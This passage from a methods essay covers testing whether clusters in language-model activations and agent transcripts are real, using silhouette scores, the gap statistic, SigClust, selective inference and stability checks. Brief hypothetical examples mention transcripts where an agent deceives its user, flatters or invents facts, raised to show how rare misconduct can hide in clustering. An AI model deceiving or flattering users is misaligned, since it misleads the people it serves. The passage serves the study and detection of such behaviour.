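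The simpler explanation for Saban's highest score, an ASW of 0.92, is that many of the data points were identical. Each point represented one of 363 multi-turn conversations and recorded only whether each of five models passed or failed, so only 32 different points were possible. Even if coin flips had decided every result, about 11 conversations would share each pattern of passes and failures, and clustering them by pattern would give a perfect score of 1. In the largest real cluster, all five models failed all 162 conversations. Saban cautions against comparing the 0.92 with scores for other data.

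### Degrees, mixtures and rare types

Many behaviours come in degrees. A model can be slightly or very flattering, and an agent can check its work once or twenty times. *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies* (2026) studies simulated walking robots. Because their movements change smoothly from one step to the next, coarser partitions tended to score higher whether or not they were valid phases of movement. In *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), silhouette scores were often highest for two groups of reasoning traces, while the elbow method suggested three, so the paper sensibly analyses both.

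A transcript can also show several behaviours at once. Suppose some transcripts contain flattery and some contain an invented fact, all four combinations are equally common, and little else varies. The points form tight groups at the corners of a square. Splitting them by flattery alone gives an ASW of 0.59, while making each combination its own cluster gives nearly 1. An analyst who chooses the clustering with the higher score would report four types of transcript when only two behaviours vary. With ten independent behaviours, there would be 1,024 combinations. Venhoff and colleagues avoid this by letting a sentence belong to up to three categories.

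The behaviours that matter most for safety may be very rare. If 10 transcripts in 10,000 show an agent deceiving its user, lowering the silhouette width of all ten from 1 to −1 would reduce the ASW by only 0.002. A search for the best k could therefore miss this type of behaviour without any visible change in the score. Analysts also sometimes discard small clusters. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) sorts an access-control agent's outputs into clusters of 58 and 37, plus three single cases that it treats as negligible. Those three may well have been harmless, but someone looking for rare misconduct should read them first.

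Embeddings add another problem, because they mostly represent what a text is about. In *Behavior Latticing* (2026), a standard algorithm grouped notes about people's computer use by topic, such as a local festival, rather than by motive. Embeddings can also spread one kind of behaviour over many clusters. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) collected descriptions of more than 30,000 faulty reasoning steps and clustered their embeddings. This produced 138 clusters and left 14 percent of the descriptions unclustered. They then merged by hand the clusters that shared an underlying kind of mistake, which left eight categories, such as reversing cause and effect. Clusters can also form by response length, as Zhang and colleagues found with their autoencoder directions.

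### Useful divisions without gaps

A division can be useful even if the data have no clusters. The prompts within each piece only need to be more alike than the prompts in the data as a whole. Suppose a quantity rises steadily along an unbroken line of prompts, and you want to estimate its average from five of them. If you cut the line into five equal pieces and draw one prompt at random from each, the variance of the estimate is 25 times smaller than if you draw all five at random from the whole line.

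Saban's 25 task clusters had an ASW of just 0.12, but they helped to rank a new model's weaknesses from a small number of test tasks. The clusters were built without that model. With 50 tasks spread across the clusters, the estimated ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the true one, compared with 0.34 for random tasks and 0.64 for tasks spread across benchmarks. The comparison favours the clusters somewhat, because the weaknesses to be ranked were failure rates in those same clusters. The advantage also disappeared at 100 tasks, where spreading them across benchmarks did slightly better (0.76 against 0.74).

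Pham and colleagues divided their eight categories into four errors of logic and four errors in handling evidence. Human annotators who independently labelled the same steps agreed well on the category (0.75 on a scale where chance agreement is 0). This is good support for using the categories as labels, whether or not the original 138 clusters are real.

For summaries, an arbitrary k is often fine. *TraceDance* (2026) sorts agent sessions into 20 domains and 20 types of task to describe what the collection contains, with k fixed in advance. It tests the agents' conduct separately, using a predefined catalogue of 28 families of behaviour. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) uses the silhouette to choose k for a summary of posts and comments on a social network for AI agents. The best scores were only 0.13 for posts, with 9 groups, and 0.16 for comments, with 48 groups, which is close to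 the search limit of 50. HDBSCAN had also left half of the posts and 40 percent of the comments unclustered, and a second step then assigned each to the nearest topic. The groups still give an overview of the conversations, but they aren't evidence that the agents have 48 kinds of discussion.

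## Tests that supply what the score leaves out

To claim that clusters exist, an analyst has to know what score the same procedure gives on data without clusters. That score depends heavily on how the analyst generates that data.

### The gap statistic and its reference

The best-known comparison of this kind is the gap statistic, introduced in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set* (Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie, 2001). It uses W, the sum of squared distances from the points to their cluster centres, rather than the silhouette. W shrinks as k grows even if the data have no clusters.

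1. Cluster the data for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and record log W each time.
2. Generate many reference data sets without clusters, cluster them in the same way, and average their values of log W for each k.
3. Subtract the real value from the reference average. The difference is the gap for that k.
4. Choose the smallest k whose gap is at least as large as the next one, after allowing for simulation error.

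W exists for k = 1, so the gap statistic can report a single cluster, which the ASW can't.

*Uncovering the formation of ultra-compact dwarf galaxies by multivariate statistical analysis* (2012) describes the two usual reference distributions. One is uniform over a box bounded by the lowest and highest observed values of each coordinate. The other is uniform over a box built the same way along the data's principal axes.

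The plain box is a poor reference for activations because it discards the correlations between coordinates. Correlated coordinates concentrate the variance in a few directions, and a stretched cloud is much easier to cut than a round one. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding*, give the exact size of the effect. If λ₁ is the largest variance along any principal axis and Σλ the total, the best cut of a single Gaussian cloud into two leaves this share of the variation inside the halves:

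1 − (2/π) × λ₁/Σλ.

For a round cloud in 4,096 dimensions, the cut removes 0.016 percent of the variance. For a stretched cloud with 30 percent of its variance in one direction, the cut removes 19 percent, about 1,200 times as much. Neither cloud has clusters, but the stretched one would easily look clustered when compared with a round reference.

The aligned box keeps most of the stretching. *Algorithms for Internal Validation Clustering Measures in the Post Genomic Era* (2011) cites simulations in which the aligned box clearly outperformed the plain one, but also experiments in which the gap statistic overestimated k. In the high-dimensional simulations of *A Graph-based Approach to Estimating the Number of Clusters in High-dimensional Settings* (2024), the aligned version chose too few clusters when the dimensions were correlated, and the silhouette didn't work well either. Both boxes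 are also sensitive to outliers. A single extreme activation vector stretches the box and gives the reference a dominant direction that the other points lack.

The logarithm in the gap statistic can also cause errors. *A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function* (2011) simulated 1,000 data sets in 100 dimensions, with 50 points per cluster. The original gap statistic missed the true number of clusters every time, while a version without the logarithm found it.

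### SigClust

SigClust tests whether the data could have come from a single Gaussian cloud. It splits the data into two groups with k-means and computes the cluster index, which is the variation within the groups divided by the total variation. It then simulates Gaussian clouds with variances estimated from the data and splits each in the same way. If the real index is lower than nearly all the simulated ones, the test rejects the single-cloud hypothesis.

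The variances are hard to estimate when there are fewer points than dimensions. Huang and colleagues tested several estimates on single Gaussian clouds of 100 points in 1,000 dimensions, with 100 clouds of each shape. The table shows how often SigClust wrongly rejected the hypothesis of a single cloud at a 5 percent threshold.

| Variances of the cloud | True variances | Sample variances | Original estimate | Combined estimate |
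|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 1,000, the rest 1 | 5% | 0% | 100% | 1% |
| One of 30, the rest 1 | 7% | 0% | 58% | 5% |
| Ten of 100, the rest 1 | 9% | 0% | 35% | 0% |
| All 1 | 19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The original estimate raised every small variance to a common noise level. In the first three rows this made the total variance too large, so the reference was rounder than the data and the test was too likely to report clusters. Using the sample variances causes the opposite error. They exaggerate the dominant directions, so the test often misses real clusters. Huang and colleagues recommend a combined method that simulates with two estimates and keeps the lower index.

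The 19 percent in the last row is odd. With the true variances, the data and the reference have the same distribution, so treating them identically should give about 5 percent. Perhaps k-means searched the real data more thoroughly, or the curve used to calculate p-values fitted badly. Such a test should use the same number of random starts for the real and reference data.

SigClust can also miss real groups, so a failed test is not evidence that a division is useless. *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) shows a case where SigClust fails to confirm a small group of outliers. In Huang and colleagues' breast cancer data, two subtypes with 154 and 81 patients had a p-value of 1 under the combined method. Huang and colleagues describe the pair as a stretched Gaussian with an important clinical division inside it.

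### A reference test for activations

The variances don't have to be estimated at all. If the data come from a single Gaussian cloud, then all data sets with the same mean and the same sample covariance (the observed variances and correlations) are equally likely. Chen and Gao (2026), in *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance*, use this fact to compare pairs of clusters, but it also gives a reference for a whole pipeline:

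1. Fix every step in advance, including the normalisation, the reduction, the range of k and the number of random starts. Run the pipeline on the real activation vectors and record the highest ASW.
2. Subtract the mean from the original vectors and find their principal axes. Each point now has one coordinate per axis.
3. Replace these coordinates with random normal numbers. Adjust each column to have mean zero, no correlation with the other columns and exactly the observed variance. Convert the result back into activation vectors.
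4. Run the whole pipeline on these artificial vectors, including the reduction and the search over k, and record the highest ASW.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are 999 reference scores. If m of them are at least as high as the real score, the p-value is (m + 1)/1,000.

The score on the real data has to exceed the best reference score over all k, so searching many values of k doesn't give it an unfair advantage. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) lists rerunning the complete procedure on homogeneous data as one of three valid strategies after clustering. The random-partition comparison from the mathematics study doesn't do this, because it never runs k-means on data without clusters.

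The p-value is exact for independent Gaussian points in any number of dimensions, but prompts often aren't independent. If a data set contains 50 questions with 20 paraphrases each, the paraphrases will form groups because of how the prompts were written, and the test will detect those groups.

Matching the covariance also limits how much real clusters can stand out from the reference, because the separation between them adds to the variance that the reference is built to match. If the structure lies in one or two directions, the remaining variance is spread thinly over many others, and k-means cuts the data in half, then the ASW is proportional to the squared distance between the means of the halves. The table gives this squared distance divided by the variance along the direction of the cut.

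| Shape | Squared distance between halves | ASW relative to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian cloud | 2.55 | 1.00 |
| Evenly filled disk | 2.88 | 1.13 |
| Evenly filled line | 3.00 | 1.18 |
| Ring | 3.24 | 1.27 |
| Two tight, equal clusters | 4.00 | 1.57 |

Even perfect clusters score only 57 percent above the reference here. With enough points, the test would also give a small p-value for the disk, the line and the ring, none of which has a gap. Huang and colleagues report that SigClust gives significant results for an evenly filled disk. A small p-value therefore shows that the data aren't a single Gaussian cloud, but they could still be a continuum. Heavy tails can also produce a small p-value, since a few distant points can form a cluster with a high score.

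### Looking for a gap

Unimodality tests check whether the data have more than one peak. The dip test, for example, measures how far the observed distribution along a line is from the closest single-peaked distribution. Data spread evenly along a line pass as single-peaked, although a Gaussian reference would reject them. *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (2016) keeps SigClust's simulation approach but replaces its Gaussian reference with a single-peaked one, because SigClust isn't suited to non-Gaussian data.

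The dip test needs a single direction, and the line between two cluster centres is a natural choice. But in high dimensions, the same points can't be used both to choose the line and to run the test. If 200 vectors from one round cloud in 4,096 dimensions are divided at random into two equal groups, the groups will be about 9 standard deviations apart along the line between their means. This happens because each point pulls its own group's mean towards itself, and with only 100 points per group, these small pulls add up to a wide gap across 4,096 dimensions.

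The solution is to find the centres with half the prompts, then project the other half onto the line without assigning them to clusters. A single Gaussian cloud will then have one peak. If the pipeline includes PCA, the analyst should fit it on the first half too.

A ring can also produce two peaks, because its points bunch up at both ends when projected onto a line. Plotting the held-out points in two or three dimensions helps, as does computing an index such as DBCV that measures gaps directly.

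### Testing whether two clusters differ

After clustering, researchers often test whether the cluster means differ significantly, as Pomerants and colleagues did with their attention heads. An ordinary test assumes that the groups don't depend on the data being tested, so it isn't valid for groups that k-means produced from that data. In Chen and Gao's simulations, the ordinary test rejected true null hypotheses 85 to 100 percent of the time, instead of 5 percent.

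Testing on separate data doesn't fix this. In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) clustered half of the points and assigned each remaining point to a cluster by its nearest neighbours. The ordinary test on the second half still gave far too many false positives, because the assignment had sorted those points by position too.

Their correction, called selective inference, compares the observed difference only with data sets that would have produced the same clusters. Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, adapted it to k-means:

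1. Measure the distance between the means of the two clusters.
2. Imagine sliding the clusters together or apart along the line between their means, leaving everything else unchanged.
3. Find all the distances at which k-means would go through the same steps and return the same clusters.
4. Calculate how likely chance is to produce a distance at least as large as the observed one, given that it must be one of those distances.

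In one of Chen and Witten's examples, the means were 4.37 apart, and the same clusters appeared only at distances above 3.59. The ordinary test compares 4.37 with all the distances chance could produce, whereas the selective test compares it only with those above 3.59. In simulations with 2 to 100 dimensions, the selective test controlled its error rate. Chen and Witten also applied it to 1,000 immune cells of a single type, described by 500 genes, which k-means divided into five clusters. Every pair of clusters differed significantly under the ordinary test, but none did under the selective test.

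This version requires the covariance of the noise, which again is hard to estimate. An estimate from within the clusters is too small, because k-means has made the clusters compact. Chen and Gao found that with this estimate the test rejected 16.1 percent of true null hypotheses. An estimate from all the data together is safe but too large when there are real clusters, and in one setting it reduced the detection rate from 78 to 18 percent. Chen and Gao's own test avoids the estimate by using random data with the same sample covariance. It rejected 5.7 percent of true null hypotheses and detected 99 percent of real differences in the same setting.

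Their application to text embeddings is close to what interpretability researchers do. They took 300 drug reviews, 100 each for birth control, depression and acne, reduced the 384-dimensional embeddings to 20 principal components and ran k-means with k = 3. The clusters largely matched the three conditions, and their test found a significant difference between each pair of clusters, with p-values of 0.005 or less. They then took 75 negative reviews of birth control and split them in two. The ordinary test gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹³, but theirs gave 0.14. They had computed the 20 components from other reviews, so the reduction didn't depend on the points being tested.

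This test requires the two clusters together to contain at least two more points than there are dimensions, which means 4,098 vectors in a 4,096-dimensional layer but only 22 after a reduction to 20 dimensions. A search over k also affects which clusters the analyst tests. The slower version of Chen and Gao's test can account for this because it works with any repeatable clustering procedure, so the analyst can include the search and rerun it at every step. With five clusters there are ten pairs to test, so the analyst needs a stricter threshold or a joint test such as the one in *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (2024).

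Some researchers cluster the output of a second network, such as an autoencoder trained on activations. *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) extends selective inference to clusters found in a network's internal space, but its theory doesn't cover a network trained on the same data it then clusters.

A valid p-value still doesn't show a gap between the clusters. Chen and Gao's null hypothesis is that all the points in both clusters share one mean and differ only by Gaussian noise. If prompts vary steadily along a line, those at one end have a different mean from those at the other, so the test should reject the null hypothesis.

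### Repeating the clustering

To check whether a partition is repeatable, an analyst can randomly split the prompts into two halves and run the whole pipeline on each. The analyst then assigns each point in the second half to the nearest cluster centre from the first, and uses the ARI to compare these assignments with the clusters found directly in the second half. Held-out assignment is valid here because it is used to measure agreement between two partitions, not a difference in means. Rerunning k-means on the same points with new random seeds is a weaker check because it shows only whether the algorithm finds the same clusters each time in that sample.

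In high dimensions, the bootstrap raises the average silhouette width (ASW) because it draws points with replacement. This creates exact copies, which are at distance 0 from each other while all the other points are nearly equally far away. In a cluster of 200, each point has about one copy on average, which lowers a, the mean distance from a point to the rest of its cluster, by about 0.5 percent and raises the ASW by about 0.005. That increase is almost as large as the entire ASW of two real clusters with centres 10 apart in 4,096 dimensions, which was 0.006. Drawing half of the points without replacement avoids the copies.

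A wrong partition can be very stable. A single Gaussian cloud has no boundary in it, but if it is much longer in one direction than in any other, k-means with k = 2 will always cut it across the middle. For two independent samples of 1,000 points, the cuts differ in position by about 0.06 standard deviations on average, and only about 2 percent of points change sides. The ARI between the two partitions is about 0.9.

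A perfectly even ring gives less stable results because the cuts can fall anywhere. If two runs divide it into five equal arcs from random starting positions, the average ARI is 0.58. Small variations in density could make different runs cut in similar places, which would raise the ARI. A high ARI is therefore useful mainly when compared with the ARI of structureless references put through the same procedure.

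### Testing what the clusters mean

Labels from outside the activations can show what a partition corresponds to. Researchers should calculate the adjusted Rand index between the clusters and the label they care about, and do the same for simpler explanations, such as prompt length, last token and source. They can get a p-value by shuffling the labels, because the clustering didn't use those labels. If longer prompts tend to have a particular label, shuffling only among prompts of similar length tests whether the clusters match the label more closely than length alone would explain.

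The ARI penalises a partition that is finer than the labels. If two equally common labels each split into two equal clusters, every cluster is pure, but the ARI is only 0.5. Clustering accuracy, another external measure that Wang and Ye use, matches each label with only one cluster, so it would be 50 percent. A table of labels by cluster shows that the clusters are subdivisions of the labels.

A harder test is whether the clusters help predict the model's behaviour. Suppose the model refuses 80 percent of the prompts in one cluster and 20 percent in another. The analyst can fit one predictor to the cluster labels and another to the 20 coordinates, then compare them on held-out prompts. If the coordinates predict refusals and the labels add nothing, refusals are related to a prompt's position, and the boundary between the clusters may be irrelevant. If the prompts lie on a continuum, those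 just on either side of the boundary should have similar refusal rates. A sudden change there would be evidence of two types of prompt.

Interventions can show whether the difference between clusters affects the model's behavior. The researcher adds the difference between two cluster means to the activations of prompts in one cluster and checks whether the model starts to behave as it does on prompts in the other. Adding a random vector of the same length serves as a control, because any large enough change can disrupt a model. Venhoff and colleagues used a similar control by choosing the category of reasoning at random.

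A continuum could give the same result, as with the changes of approach in the mathematics study. Even an abrupt change in behaviour doesn't prove that there are separate clusters, because later layers can turn a gradual change in activations into a sudden switch.

### Reading a score of 0.20

Imagine a study that collects 1,000 activation vectors with 4,096 coordinates, reduces them to 20 principal components and runs k-means for k from 2 to 12. The highest ASW is 0.20, at k = 5. At least three kinds of data could produce a score close to this:

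- five equally distant round clusters with a variance of 1 along each of the 20 components and centres 4.7 apart, where a flat boundary between any two would misclassify about 1 percent of their points;
- a ring that holds two thirds of the variance, which scores about 0.19 when cut into five arcs;
- a single Gaussian cloud whose variances fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on to 1/20, which scores about 0.14 when cut in half.

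The study should report the ASW for every k, alongside the range of scores from the structureless references. It should also give the cluster sizes, the silhouette plot, the distance measure, the share of variance that the 20 components keep, and the upper bound on the ASW, which shows how much higher the score could have been. It should then score the same labels in the original space. If the components keep 40 percent of the variance and the clusters are equally far apart, an ASW of 0.20 can be expected to fall to about 0.08 there, even though the clusters are no less real.

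The table gives some possible results and the conclusion that each would support.

| Imagined result | What the study could conclude |
|---|---|
| 300 of 999 references score 0.20 or more | The score gives no evidence of clusters. The five groups may still be a useful summary. |
| No reference scores above 0.17 | The vectors aren't a single Gaussian cloud. They may form clusters or a continuum of another shape. |
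| Held-out vectors leave an almost empty region between every pair of clusters | There are gaps between the groups, so clusters exist. |
| The ASW is 0.20 at k = 5 and 0.19 at k = 4 and k = 6 | The number of clusters is uncertain, even if there are gaps. |
| Selective tests give p-values below 0.005 for all ten pairs | The groups have different means. There may or may not be gaps between them. |
| Two halves of the data agree with an ARI of 0.9, compared with 0.5 for the references | The partition is more repeatable than the covariance alone would explain. |
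| The ARI is 0.6 with the model's method of solution and 0.02 with prompt length | The groups correspond to the method, and length doesn't explain them. |
| Shifting activations between clusters changes the method, while random shifts don't | The model's behaviour depends on the difference between the groups. |

These results can occur in almost any combination. Suppose the real score is higher than every reference score, the partition is repeatable and it matches the method of solution, but the held-out vectors fill the space between the cluster centres. These results would support the claim that the activations vary continuously with the method and that the clustering divided this variation into five parts, but not that the model has five methods.
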